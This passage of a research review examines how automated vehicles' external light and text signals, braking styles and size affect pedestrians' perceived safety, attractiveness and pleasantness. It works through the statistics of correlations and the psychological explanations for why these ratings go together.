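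Averages like these cannot show whether the people who felt safer were also the people who liked the interface. Suppose ten people rate an AV with and without a projection. Five of them find it two points safer with the projection but no more interesting, and the other five find it two points more interesting but no safer. Both averages rise by one point, even though nobody gave higher ratings on both scales.

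Real data usually lie between this extreme and perfect agreement. If the individual changes in the path projection study followed a bell curve, a gain of 1.0 standard deviations would mean that about 84% of people felt safer, and a gain of 0.65 that about 74% gave a higher hedonic rating. At least 58% would then have done both, and as many as 74% could have. Smaller gains would guarantee little or no overlap. Researchers need each person's pair of ratings to find out how closely the two are related.

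The averages also don't show whether one rating influences the other. The researchers controlled who saw which interface and when, so they can reasonably say that the interface changed both ratings, but it could have changed each for a different reason. A projected path may make people feel safer because it shows where the vehicle will go, and may interest them because it is new to them. To find out whether an appealing signal feels safer because it is appealing, researchers would have to change its appearance while keeping its meaning, timing and visibility the same.

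### What a light signal should show

Simpler experiments with lights preceded the recent designs. In the second Wizard-of-Oz experiment by Habibovic and colleagues, 24 people crossed a lane in a parking garage in front of a Volvo with a light strip at the top of its windscreen. A short section in the middle of the strip glowed while the car was in automated mode, and the light spread to both sides when the car was about to yield.

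Pedestrians gave a median safety rating of 5 out of 5 when the approaching car was an ordinary one with an attentive driver. The median was 3 when the car appeared to be driving itself without the lights, and 5 when it appeared to be driving itself with them. When the car had already stopped, the medians in the same three conditions were 5, 4 and 5. The lights made no significant difference when the car passed before the pedestrian reached the lane, and participants explained that such a car was no threat to them.

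The lights therefore restored the feeling of safety that people had with an ordinary car. They may have done more, but the median of 5 was already at the top of the scale, so the ratings could not show it. It is also unclear how much of the drop to 3 was due to automation. The person at the dummy wheel was reading a newspaper in automated mode, and several participants said they missed the driver's acknowledgement. An empty seat might have bothered them either more or less than a person who ignored them.

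In the first experiment, nine people rated their emotions with the Self-Assessment Manikin. On average, they felt better, slightly calmer and more in control when the lights were on. The group was too small to establish much, but the emotional ratings changed in the same direction as the safety ratings in the second experiment.

In *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?*, Löcken and colleagues (2019) compared five interface concepts in virtual reality and found effects on safety, trust and user experience. They concluded that a good interface is easy to see, displays information on the street and uses unambiguous signals such as green lights. They added that continuously showing where the AV has detected the pedestrian seemed unnecessary and might irritate people.

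A light can show that the vehicle is driving itself (status), what it will do next (intention), or whether it has detected the pedestrian (perception). Faas, Mathis and Baumann (2020), in *External HMI for self-driving vehicles*, compared combinations of these with 59 people, who met a simulated driverless vehicle at an intersection or in a parking lot. Every interface improved perceived safety, trust and user experience, and most of the benefit came from the status light. Adding intention improved user experience further, but adding perception, which participants regarded as a gimmick, did not.

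*Impact of External Human–Machine Interface Communication Strategies of Automated Vehicles* (Wilbrink, Lau and colleagues, 2021) reports a different result at a crossing without traffic lights. The study compared a steady light band, which showed only the vehicle's status, with three changing bands that also showed its intention, its perception or both. People felt safer and gave more positive emotional ratings with the changing bands than with the steady band or no band. Ratings did not differ significantly among the three changing bands.

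Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022), in *One Solution Fits all?*, repeated the comparison online with 155 people aged 16 to 77. Participants watched videos filmed from a pedestrian's viewpoint in which an automated car or bus approached at 20 km/h in a shared space and stopped for them. The perceived safety question was again whether the vehicle's behaviour was "safety-enhancing". The scores are averages across both vehicles, and higher is better.

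| Rating | No band | Steady band | Changing band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1–7) | 4.62 | 3.68 | 5.52 |
| How well informed people felt (1–7) | 3.90 | 3.49 | 5.63 |
| Valence, or pleasantness (1–9) | 5.67 | 5.42 | 6.77 |
| Dominance, or sense of control (1–9) | 4.82 | 4.51 | 6.06 |

The changing band improved perceived safety and emotion. People also found it clearer than the steady band, with average ratings between 3.5 and 3.8, compared with just under 3 for the steady band, on a scale from 1 (confusing) to 5 (clear). Confusing-clear is only one of the word pairs for pragmatic quality, and the study did not measure hedonic quality.

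Every participant saw the vehicle without a band first, so some of the difference between no band and a band could come from practice or from growing used to the task. The 1.84-point gap in perceived safety between the steady and changing bands is better evidence, because the order of those two was random.

Lau and colleagues' finding that a steady light felt less safe than no light is surprising, because Faas and colleagues had found the status light so helpful. Faas and colleagues' participants said that it explained why nobody was driving. Lau and colleagues had already introduced the AVs and the meaning of each light before the videos began, so the steady band added little information. People who knew that a band could pulse when the vehicle braked may also have found it unsettling when the band did not change. If so, a steady light could reassure pedestrians who have never seen one that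 signals braking, but disappoint those who have.

The two studies also differ on signals that show what the vehicle perceives. One of the changing bands had a lit segment that followed the pedestrian. People who saw it reported more dominance than those whose band showed only what the vehicle intended to do (6.20 against 5.42), but they did not feel significantly safer. Perhaps being visibly tracked gives some people a sense of control, even if others see it as a gimmick.

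### Vehicle size

Lau and colleagues found that people felt safer with the car than with the bus, with average ratings of 4.71 and 4.48. They also felt better, calmer and more in control with the car. The safety gap of 0.23 points is about a quarter of the gap between the changing band and no band. The changing band helped with both vehicles, so there was little sign that a bus needs a different signal.

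However, every participant rated the car before the bus, so the order of the videos could have produced a difference this small. Other evidence makes an effect of size plausible. Lau and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which people felt safer with a tiny Renault Twizy than with a BMW saloon, partly because they thought they could get out of the Twizy's way more easily.

Size can also distort people's judgment of motion. Large objects seem to arrive sooner than small ones, which makes people more cautious, but they also seem to move more slowly. In one experiment, people judged a train and a car to be equally fast when the train was up to 13 km/h faster. Feeling slightly less safe in front of a bus may therefore be useful if it offsets a tendency to underestimate the bus's speed.

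### Braking and stopping distance

The way a vehicle stops affects how safe pedestrians feel, even when it has no signal. *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (Bellet, Laurent and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 20 younger people (average age 25) and 20 older people (average age 67). Participants stood on a virtual pavement, watched an AV stop for them in eight ways, and rated each stop from 0 (totally unsafe) to 100 (totally safe).

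The AV stopped five or two metres away. It braked evenly over 28 metres, strongly then gently, gently then strongly, or in an emergency stop over eight metres. From the same speed, stopping in eight metres instead of 28 takes three and a half times the deceleration.

Younger and older people both felt safer when the AV stopped five metres away. At that distance, the three gradual ways of braking all scored above 80, while the emergency stop scored only 51 among younger people and 67 among older people. The older participants rated the emergency stop 36 points lower when they experienced it as passengers in a moving simulator.

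Bellet and colleagues conclude that older pedestrians have trouble seeing how abruptly a vehicle brakes. This fits earlier research on how older people judge vehicle speeds and would explain why they noticed the harshness once they could feel it. But there is no objectively correct score, since the AV did stop five metres away. Some older participants may have seen the hard braking clearly and cared only that the vehicle stopped in time.

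The AV then used an interface that projected a flashing amber crossing while it braked and a green one once it had stopped. The interface did not change the general ranking of the stops, and people still preferred the longer distance. But it raised the scores for two of the gradual stops at two metres to above 80 and narrowed the age gap for the emergency stop at two metres from 15 points to 10. Participants always rated the stops without the interface first, so practice may account for part of these changes.

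In *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, Tian, Luo and Tan (2025) measured anxiety and perceived risk. They showed 23 people in their twenties videos of a real car stopping in front of them. The car was travelling at 50 km/h when it was 50 metres away. In some videos it braked mildly throughout, in others it braked late and hard, and in the rest it slowed early, stayed fairly fast and then braked hard at the end. In half of the videos, a screen on the front of the car displayed "please cross" in green Chinese characters.

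Harsher braking increased anxiety and perceived risk. The text reduced both for every braking style and made the differences between the styles smaller. So a signal can partly make up for harsh braking, although the car in these videos always stopped and the text was always correct.

In interviews, participants said that the car that slowed early seemed to be yielding, but they became unsure when it then held its speed. The text on the green sign could resolve that doubt. However, some participants had difficulty reading it while the car was moving, so part of the reassurance may have come from the sign lighting up rather than from its words.

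## How closely do perceived safety, attractiveness and pleasantness go together?

Researchers can tell how closely perceived safety, attractiveness and pleasantness go together only if the same people rate all three, and many studies leave out at least one. Colley and colleagues list time taken, trust, perceived safety and mental demand as the standard measures for external interfaces, but not attractiveness or emotion.

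Wang and colleagues measured all three after every encounter and reported the correlations. For each design, people who felt safer also tended to find the interface more attractive, and usually found the encounter more pleasant. These correlations do not show that a more attractive interface would make people feel safer, and the comparison of the designs gives little support for that idea.

### Four designs for a pedestrian zone

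Wang and colleagues first published the experiment in a journal in 2025. They used a 360-degree camera to film a pedestrian zone in Sydney that automated passenger pods sometimes drive through, then added a computer model of one of the pods. Participants wearing a headset saw the pod coming towards them down a familiar street.

The baseline design was the pulsing cyan light band, along with an artificial engine sound that faded as the pod slowed. The other three designs kept the band and the sound and added something to them:

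- **Glow:** the pod's whole exterior pulsed with blue light in time with the band.
- **Wave:** the pod projected shining waves onto the ground, which spread and shrank in time with the band.
- **Step:** the paving tiles lit up as the pod rolled over them and then went dark again.

The ideas came from a workshop in which ten researchers who often used the zone discussed how nature could inspire an AV's signals there. Wave imitates the bioluminescent waves sometimes seen on the local coast, and step began with the idea of a sea creature that leaves a trail of ink.

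The 25 participants were between 20 and 50 years old, and 20 of them used the zone often. The researchers asked them to imagine that they wanted to walk down the street. Each person met the pod once with each design, and the order varied between people. The pod always stopped for them. Participants said what they were thinking as it approached, then filled in the User Experience Questionnaire, the Self-Assessment Manikin and the four-pair safety scale. At the end of the session, they ranked the designs and answered interview questions.

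Participants in the Sydney study had learned beforehand that a pulsing band means the vehicle will stop, and such teaching can change the ratings. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) found that people at first trusted an AV with an external interface less than a car with a human driver, but the difference was no longer significant after researchers explained the interface. People who see the pulsing band for the first time might therefore feel less safe than the Sydney participants did.

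### Spearman's correlation

Wang and colleagues used Spearman's correlation coefficient, which measures how similarly two sets of ratings rank people. The first step is to replace each person's score with a rank, as in this invented example with five people.

| Person | Perceived safety | Rank | Attractiveness | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | −1 |
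| B | 0.25 | 2 | 0.00 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1.00 | 3 | 1.00 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 1.75 | 4 | 2.50 | 5 | −1 |
| E | 2.50 | 5 | 2.00 | 4 | 1 |

If no two people have the same score on a scale, the coefficient is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is each person's difference in rank and $n$ is the number of people. The squared differences add up to 4, so the coefficient is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A coefficient of 1 means that both ratings put everyone in the same order, −1 means that the orders are opposite, and values near 0 mean that one order says almost nothing about the other.

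Ranks suit questionnaire data because they do not depend on the steps of a scale being equal. On a scale from unsafe to safe, a move from 0 to 1 may not be as large a change as a move from 1 to 2.

If we pick two participants at random, the one who felt safer will also have found the interface more attractive about 72% of the time when the coefficient is 0.62, and about 81% of the time when it is 0.82. With no relationship, it would be 50%. These figures assume that the ratings follow a bell curve.

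### The correlations with perceived safety

For each design, the table gives the coefficient between perceived safety and each of the other ratings. An asterisk marks coefficients that differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

| Rating | Light band only | Glow | Wave | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 0.62* | 0.82* | 0.64* | 0.50* |
| Dependability | 0.77* | 0.74* | 0.77* | 0.67* |
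| Perspicuity | 0.63* | 0.55* | 0.64* | 0.61* |
| Efficiency | 0.65* | 0.59* | 0.54* | 0.53* |
| Stimulation | 0.40* | 0.57* | 0.56* | 0.25 |
| Novelty | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Valence (pleasantness) | 0.62* | 0.76* | 0.37 | 0.71* |
| Arousal | −0.56* | −0.42* | −0.39 | −0.42* |
| Dominance (sense of control) | 0.71* | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Attractiveness and pleasantness were also correlated, with coefficients of 0.79 for the light band, 0.84 for glow, 0.53 for wave and 0.71 for step. Perceived safety, attractiveness and pleasantness are therefore all related, and on average no pair is much more strongly correlated than the others.

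Perceived safety was most consistently related to dependability, which is unsurprising because one of the four word pairs used to measure dependability is "not secure/secure". It was hardly related to novelty, which is how inventive people found a design.

People who found the interface stimulating tended to feel safer, but people who felt more aroused tended to feel less safe. The two ratings were almost unrelated, with correlation coefficients between −0.09 and 0.25. A pedestrian can find a light display exciting while feeling calm, or be alarmed by one without finding it interesting. Designers who want a "stimulating" interface therefore need to know whether they want to interest pedestrians or raise their arousal.

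### How precise the coefficients are

With only 25 people, a coefficient could easily have come out quite different in another group. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert the coefficient $r$ to

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, or 0.213 for 25 people. A coefficient of 0.62 gives $z$ = 0.725. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from 0.307 to 1.143, and converting those values back gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.30 to 0.82. The method was designed for ordinary correlations, so for ranks the true interval is probably a little wider.

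The link between safety and attractiveness with the light band could therefore be fairly weak or very strong. The coefficient between safety and pleasantness with wave is 0.37, with an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.67. This interval includes zero, so the coefficient has no asterisk, but it also includes the light band's coefficient of 0.62. The results therefore don't show that pleasantness and safety go together with the light band but not with wave.

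We also cannot rank the designs by how closely attractiveness and safety are related. The coefficients differ most between glow (0.82, interval about 0.63 to 0.92) and step (0.50, interval about 0.13 to 0.75), but even these intervals overlap. This gap is also the largest of six, and the largest of several differences is often sizeable by chance alone. The near-zero coefficients for novelty are imprecise too, since an estimate of 0.00 is compatible with values from about −0.4 to 0.4.

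Another difficulty is that testing many coefficients can produce significant results by chance. Wang and colleagues' two tables hold 108 coefficients, including those between emotion and user experience. If none of the ratings were related, about five would still reach the 5% level by chance. The actual number was 54. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the general pattern, though it could account for some of the weaker results, such as the coefficient of 0.40 between safety and stimulation with the light band.

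The Bonferroni correction, a common safeguard when running many tests, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Wang and colleagues report using it when they compared pairs of designs, but not for the correlations. With 108 tests, the level would fall from 0.05 to about 0.0005, and a coefficient would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant. All four coefficients between safety and dependability would meet this threshold, but only the one for glow would between safety and attractiveness. This standard is probably too strict, because the scales overlap and the same people rated every design, so the 108 tests are far from independent. For the same reason, four similar coefficients in one row of the table are weaker confirmation than four separate studies would be.

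### How the average ratings differed

The correlations describe differences between people who saw the same design. Comparing average ratings shows the effects of the designs themselves. These are the differences that remained significant after the Bonferroni correction.

| Rating | Significant differences between designs |
|---|---|
| Perceived safety | Glow lower than the light band and step |
| Attractiveness | Wave higher than glow |
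| Pleasantness | Step higher than glow |
| Arousal | Glow higher than the light band |
| Novelty | Glow, wave and step all higher than the light band |
| Dependability | Glow lower than the light band |
| Stimulation, perspicuity, efficiency | None |

Glow stood out because people found it more novel than the plain light band and felt more aroused, but also found it less dependable and felt less safe. The interviews suggest this was because some people took the flashing exterior as a demand to move. One person took the light as a polite "Excuse me, please move", while another found such a large area of colour confronting. The explanation everyone had read beforehand covered only the band, and a whole flashing vehicle may have seemed like a different signal.

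Glow's blue colour may have contributed. Blue is a colour of emergency lights in many countries, which may be one reason why glow reminded people of emergency vehicles. The researchers first made glow cyan, but changed the exterior to blue after a pilot test with four people suggested that the cyan band would be hard to see against a cyan vehicle. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the colour from that of the size of the lit area.

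Some people interpreted glow differently. One participant said the flashing made it obvious that the pod would stop, and felt a little safer than with the other designs. This disagreement might explain why glow has the highest coefficient between safety and attractiveness. Seeing the flashing as a clear sign that the pod would stop could make people both like the design and feel safe, and seeing it as a demand could have the opposite effect on both.

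Wang and colleagues attribute the unpleasantness of glow to this reversal of meaning and cite earlier research in which people were confused and frustrated when an interface seemed to malfunction. They also say that glow made people feel less in control. Some interviews support this, but dominance ratings did not differ significantly between the designs.

### Does an attractive design make people feel safer?

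Wang and colleagues conclude that an attractive and stimulating interface is likely to make pedestrians in shared spaces feel safer and better.

They argue in part that a quick, clear signal serves a pedestrian who wants to cross a road, but someone lingering in a shared space may care more about whether the AV disturbs her. One participant imagined chatting with a group there when the pod came by with its waves, and said the group might shift a little and keep an eye on it but would carry on talking.

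The interviews give the argument some support. Thirteen people described the new designs as interesting, fun or engaging, and fourteen said the designs reassured them by reinforcing the message that the pod would stop. Five found wave relaxing or calming, and one of them compared it to "breathing bubbles that reminds me to breathe". Seven thought somebody had deliberately tried to improve their experience of the place. One of these seven wanted to trust the AV because they felt its designers had meant it to coexist with people.

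On average, none of the three new designs felt significantly safer than the plain light band, and glow felt less safe. None was significantly more attractive, stimulating or pleasant than the band either. Novelty was the only favourable quality that all three clearly increased, and it had almost no relationship with perceived safety. Since novelty is half of hedonic quality, "feeling hedonic" is too broad a description of what went with feeling safer.

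The comparison between step and glow fits the conclusion better, because people found step both safer and more pleasant. But the simplest explanation is that many people read glow as "get out of my way", which would probably make it score badly for both safety and pleasantness, whether or not a pleasant design adds to the feeling of safety.

A study of this size could have missed real improvements. With 25 people and six pairs of designs to compare, a corrected test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. Step may well feel somewhat safer than the light band. People did seem to like it: 12 of the 25 ranked it first, and its average rank was 1.84, compared with 2.32 for wave, 2.80 for the light band and 3.04 for glow. (Wang and colleagues report very strong statistical evidence for this order, but their test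 statistic of 51.32 does not match these averages, which give about 12.7. The order is safer as a description of this group than as a prediction about others.)

Ratings of attractiveness and safety can be highly correlated even if the choice of design makes no difference to them. Suppose one person gives every design a 2 for both attractiveness and safety, another gives all 1s, and a third gives all 0s. The correlation is 1 for each design, but switching designs would change nobody's ratings. The real data may be closer to this than the coefficients suggest. Wang and colleagues report that participants' agreement on the order of the designs for perceived safety was only 0.11, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

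A more direct test would use changes within each person. Researchers could subtract each participant's ratings of the light band from their ratings of step, then check whether the participants whose attractiveness scores rose most also had the largest rises in safety scores. Wang and colleagues have the ratings needed for this but do not report such an analysis. They cannot publish the data for ethical reasons, but other researchers can ask to discuss access.

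Even a positive result would leave the cause of the change unclear, because the designs differed in more than their looks. Sixteen participants used the lights to get information about space. Several thought the tiles in the step design showed the pod's planned path, although the tiles lit up only as the pod rolled over them. Some used the wave and step designs to tell safe ground from unsafe ground. Someone might have felt safer with step because she thought she knew where the pod was going.

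### Correlations from other studies

*Improving External Communication of Automated Vehicles Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) allows a partial comparison. In its virtual reality experiment, 37 people each crossed a two-lane road 20 times in front of an AV with a light panel on its front. The panel's colour, transparency, blinking, size and position changed between crossings, as did the loudness of a voice that said "Stopping". Everyone saw the same five designs first. Software then used each person's ratings to choose the next design, searching for combinations that the person would rate highly on every measure.

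Participants rated perceived safety on the same four word pairs as in the Sydney study. They rated looks on a single statement about whether the display was visually appealing, which is narrower than attractiveness on the User Experience Questionnaire. The strongest correlation the researchers highlight was 0.71, between visual appeal and acceptance (how useful and satisfying people found the display). Trust and predictability correlated at 0.65.

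Trust and perceived safety correlated at 0.43 when the researchers included only the designs for which no other design the same person tried was better on one measure without being worse on another. The correlation was higher across all designs, as we would expect, because leaving out designs that score badly on everything removes much of the evidence that good ratings go together.

Perceived safety rose over the 20 crossings, while visual appeal stayed roughly constant. People can therefore come to feel safer in front of an AV without finding its display more attractive. The researchers think some of the rise came from people getting used to an AV that stopped for them. Visual appeal may have had little room to improve, because the best designs already averaged about 6 on what appears to be a seven-point scale.

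These coefficients are not directly comparable with those from Sydney. Wang and colleagues calculated the Sydney coefficients across people who had all seen the same design. The optimisation study pooled all the crossings, so its coefficients reflect differences between people, differences between designs and changes over time. Twenty ratings from one person also provide less information than one rating from each of twenty people.

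Surveys about AVs in general also link perceived safety to other judgments. In *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*, 212 people watched a two-minute video about fully automated vehicles and answered questions online. Perceived safety was strongly related to the factors that predicted their intention to cross, including how much control they expected to have over the crossing. However, they had little experience of such vehicles, rating it 1.67 out of 5 on average, and they did not rate a particular encounter. In the Sydney study, people rated their sense of control just after encountering the pod. These ratings correlated with perceived safety at 0.71 for the light band but only 0.20 to 0.30 for the other designs.

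All these figures compare one questionnaire answer with another. Bodily measures could provide a more independent check, but they are rare. In *Physiological Measurements in Automated Vehicle-Pedestrian Research*, Wang, Tran and Tomitsch searched the literature up to May 2024 and found only nine studies of pedestrians and AVs that used them, even counting eye tracking. In one of the nine, the time pedestrians spent looking at approaching AVs was strongly related to their reported trust in the vehicles. Another used electrical brain activity to estimate how pleasant people's emotions were.

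Researchers also disagree about what a high correlation between two ratings means. Wang and colleagues treat the link between attractiveness and perceived safety as a reason to design more attractive interfaces. *Improving External Communication of Automated Vehicles Using Bayesian Optimization* instead suggests that strong correlations may make some questions redundant, and that future studies could measure just one of acceptance and visual appeal. If two questions mostly capture the same opinion, a design that scores better on one will also score better on the other, but the two higher scores will mostly reflect a single improvement.

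## Why do the three ratings go together?

Perceived safety, attractiveness and pleasantness may go together partly because their questionnaires overlap. People may also rate everything about an AV generously because they like it (the halo effect), or treat their feelings as evidence about risk (the affect heuristic). Finally, understanding what the AV is doing may make a pedestrian feel safer, feel better and like the signal more.

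The explanation matters to designers. If there is a halo effect, a better-looking light band should make people feel safer, but if the ratings go together because people understand the signal, designers would do better to make it clearer. More than one explanation may be true.

### Shared wording

Two of the four word pairs that measure perceived safety, anxious/relaxed and agitated/calm, describe emotions. A pedestrian who marks "relaxed" and "calm" will probably also pick a smiling, sleepy figure on the Self-Assessment Manikin, because she is reporting the same state twice.

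The Godspeed questionnaire, the source of both pairs, is open about this. On Bartneck's official page for it, four of the five sets ask for an impression of the robot, but the perceived safety set begins "Please rate your emotional state on these scales". (The Dutch version has the robot instruction here too, so a Dutch respondent might mark how calm the robot seemed.)

The User Experience Questionnaire also overlaps with the other scales, because it has word pairs about security and pleasantness. Its dependability scale is partly about feeling in control, which is close to dominance. Perceived safety and attractiveness share no word pair, so any overlap between them has to come from mood words in general.

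Robotics researchers have criticised the Godspeed safety scale for its focus on emotion. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* argues that feeling safe also involves beliefs about physical harm and readiness to react. According to a checklist in the HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), the original publication reported the scale's reliability but no test of its validity or of whether its items group together as intended.

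The danger scale's developers compared it with Godspeed's safety scale. Participants watched three videos of robots, rated each robot on both scales and then ranked the robots, with 104 people ranking them by danger and another 124 by safety. The two scales correlated at about −0.70 in both groups, but the danger scale predicted both rankings better. Emotion words therefore capture much of what people mean by safety, but not all of it. The comparison slightly favors the danger scale, because it has 12 questions to Godspeed's three, and longer scales usually predict better.

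### Two calculations

Discriminant validity is evidence that two scales measure different things. The Sydney experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why this evidence is hard to get.

The average correlation of about 0.80 between the four safety pairs follows from their alpha of 0.94. For $k$ items with similar variances, it is

$$\bar{r} = \frac{\alpha}{k-(k-1)\alpha}$$

Here, that is 0.94/1.18. People mostly gave "relaxed" and "safe" similar ratings, so their answers make it hard to tell an emotion from a judgment of risk.

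The other calculation allows for measurement error. Random error in two scales makes them correlate less than the qualities they measure. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{\alpha_x \alpha_y}}$$

Perceived safety and dependability correlated at 0.77 for the plain light band. Correcting for the scales' imperfect reliability (alphas of 0.94 and 0.80) raises the correlation to about 0.89. By common rules of thumb, two scales are hard to tell apart when the corrected correlation exceeds 0.85 or 0.90.

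An alpha of 0.80 implies that the dependability word pairs correlate with one another at about 0.50 on average. The same figures imply that a dependability pair correlates with a safety pair at about 0.56, which would mean that the dependability pairs fit with the safety scale at least as well as they fit with each other.

The correction is rough because it was designed for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations, and because an estimate from 25 people is imprecise. The 95% interval for 0.77 runs from about 0.54 to 0.89, or from 0.62 to slightly over 1 after correction, so the two scales could be measuring the same thing or two clearly different things.

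The one pair about security may account for part of the link between perceived safety and dependability. Suppose that people's marks for not secure/secure matched their perceived safety ratings exactly, and that the dependability pairs correlated with each other at 0.50. The two scales would then correlate at 0.79 with the security pair included and at 0.61 without it. One shared pair can therefore inflate a correlation a good deal, but a fairly strong link would remain. Researchers who have the individual answers can check this by leaving the pair out.

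Shared wording explains one detail of the Sydney results well. Depending on the design, the correlation with arousal ranged from −0.39 to −0.56 for perceived safety and from −0.28 to 0.11 for attractiveness. People who reported higher arousal gave lower safety ratings but hardly lower attractiveness ratings. We would expect this if the safety scale partly measures calm. It also suggests that the safety and attractiveness ratings are not simply two measures of the same opinion.

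A larger study of robots, *Factor Analysis of the Polish Version of Godspeed Questionnaire (Gqs)*, also found liking and safety to be separate in answers from 195 people. Factor analysis sorts questions into groups whose answers vary together, and likeability and perceived safety were two of the four groups. The Godspeed safety pairs are mostly about emotion, so this suggests that people can separate how calm they feel from how much they like a machine.

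### The halo effect

Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). When army officers rated the men under them, those who got high marks for physique also tended to get high marks for intelligence and leadership. Thorndike thought the correlations were too high and too even to be real. The officers seemed to have formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence every rating.

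The best-known version in interface design concerns beauty and ease of use. In *What is beautiful is usable*, Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000) had people use simulated cash machines with more or less attractive screens. People thought the attractive ones were easier to use, even after using them, but changes in how well the machines worked did not affect how easy they seemed. Similarly, an elegant light band might make an AV seem safer.

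Later research casts doubt on this idea. Tuch, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *Is beautiful really usable?*, varied the looks and usability of an online shop in an experiment with 80 people. Better looks did not make the shop seem easier to use. Instead, people who had struggled with a badly organised shop found it uglier afterwards, apparently because they were frustrated. By analogy, an AV that frightens pedestrians would also come to look worse to them.

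In *The Inference of Perceived Usability From Beauty*, Hassenzahl and Monk (2010) found that 25 published correlations between beauty and usability varied widely. In their own four data sets, people's general judgment of how good the product was entirely accounted for the link. People who found a website beautiful tended to think it was good, and people who thought it was good tended to assume it was easy to use.

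This matters for the Sydney results because the "attractiveness" scale of the User Experience Questionnaire mostly measures such a general judgment rather than looks. A correlation between this scale and perceived safety may show that people feel safer with an AV they approve of.

The near-zero correlations with novelty count against the simplest halo effect, in which people rate everything about a vehicle as good or everything as bad. People who rated this way would also have rated the vehicle "creative" and "inventive" when they felt safe. Measurement error cannot explain the near-zero correlations, because efficiency had a slightly lower alpha than novelty and still correlated clearly with safety.

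This objection might not rule out a halo effect that influences only some ratings. "Leading edge" is praise for a phone, but a pedestrian may prefer a vehicle that behaves conventionally. If people don't see novelty as clearly good or bad, a favourable impression of the vehicle shouldn't raise their ratings of its novelty.

### The affect heuristic

The affect heuristic is more specific than a halo effect. When people judge a risk, they draw on their feelings about it, and if those feelings are good, they judge the risk to be low.

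Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) found in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* that people tend to judge beneficial technologies as safe, although in reality risky technologies often survive because they are useful. This tendency was stronger when participants had to answer quickly. In a second experiment, reading only about a technology's benefits also changed how risky people thought it was, and reading only about its risks changed how beneficial they thought it was.

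Feelings can affect how people judge a risk, even when the feelings come from something unrelated. In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Johnson and Tversky had people read an upsetting news story about a death. The readers then gave higher estimates for many other causes of death, including ones unrelated to the story.

A pedestrian seems likely to use this shortcut, because she has only seconds to decide and cannot see what the AV's sensors have registered. But she answers the questionnaire later, when she has time to think and knows that the AV stopped.

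Lennart Sjöberg argued in *Will the Real Meaning of Affect Please Stand Up?* (2006) that many studies of affect had measured attitudes (whether people thought a technology was good or bad) and called them feelings. People who think badly of nuclear power can be expected to call it risky too. This objection applies less to the Self-Assessment Manikin, which people use to report how they feel at that moment, but their attitude towards AVs could still influence both the reported feeling and the safety rating.

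Research on robots suggests that such attitudes do matter. During the development of the danger scale, participants said how they felt about robots in general before watching any videos. Those with more negative attitudes saw more danger, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.55 in the four online samples. *Between Fear and Trust* (Zafrani, 2022) surveyed 384 older adults about a robot that leads exercise sessions. Their ratings of the robot on the User Experience Questionnaire were more strongly related to fear of robots than to trust. They rated the experience they expected to have, so the robot's behaviour cannot have caused the fear.

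Another objection is that pleasantness alone is too crude. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) found that fearful people were pessimistic about risks while angry people were optimistic, although both emotions are unpleasant. A pedestrian who is angry at an AV for intruding on a shared space might therefore find the encounter unpleasant and still think it safe to step out. If this happens often, the correlation between pleasantness and perceived safety should be weaker where AVs annoy people than where they frighten them.

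The direction of influence is also unclear. An AV that seems dangerous will cause a bad feeling, but the feeling may also come first and make the AV seem dangerous. The correlation would look the same in both cases.

### Understanding the signal

If understanding drives all the ratings, people who find a signal clear should also feel safer and better. In the Sydney experiment, perspicuity, or how clear the interface seemed, correlated with perceived safety at between 0.55 and 0.64 and with pleasantness at between 0.54 and 0.62. These correlations were unusually steady across the four designs. But a halo effect could also produce them, so a more useful test is to change people's understanding and see whether their feelings change too.

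*Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI* (Liu and Hirayama, 2023) gives the full analysis of an experiment whose first results appeared in 2021. In a Japanese parking garage, 32 people each crossed 20 times in front of a Toyota Prius. Mirror film hid the real driver, so the car appeared to have no driver unless an actor sat at a dummy steering wheel. The car never went faster than 8 km/h and always stopped.

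Participants crossed five times in front of the car with the actor, who waved them across, and five times when it seemed driverless. For the next five crossings, a display in the windscreen showed the Japanese for "not moving" once the car had stopped. The researchers chose this message because it was vague, and someone might even think that the car had broken down. They then used written instructions and a demonstration to explain when the message appeared and that it would blink twice before the car set off. Participants then crossed five more times with the same display.

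The table shows the improvement in each rating, divided by the spread of the ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Rating | Adding the message | Explaining the message |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to understand what the car intended | 0.64* | 0.44* |
| Easier to predict what it would do | 0.54* | 0.60* |
| Less danger | 0.56* | 0.33* |
| More relief | 0.54* | 0.46* |
| More trust | 0.69* | 0.23 |
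| Less hesitation | 0.65* | 0.16 |

The explanation reduced people's sense of danger and increased their relief. The car and its display looked exactly as before, so beauty cannot explain the change.

The evidence on trust is weaker. After the explanation, participants no longer trusted the driverless car significantly less than the car with the actor, but the rise in trust was too small to rule out chance.

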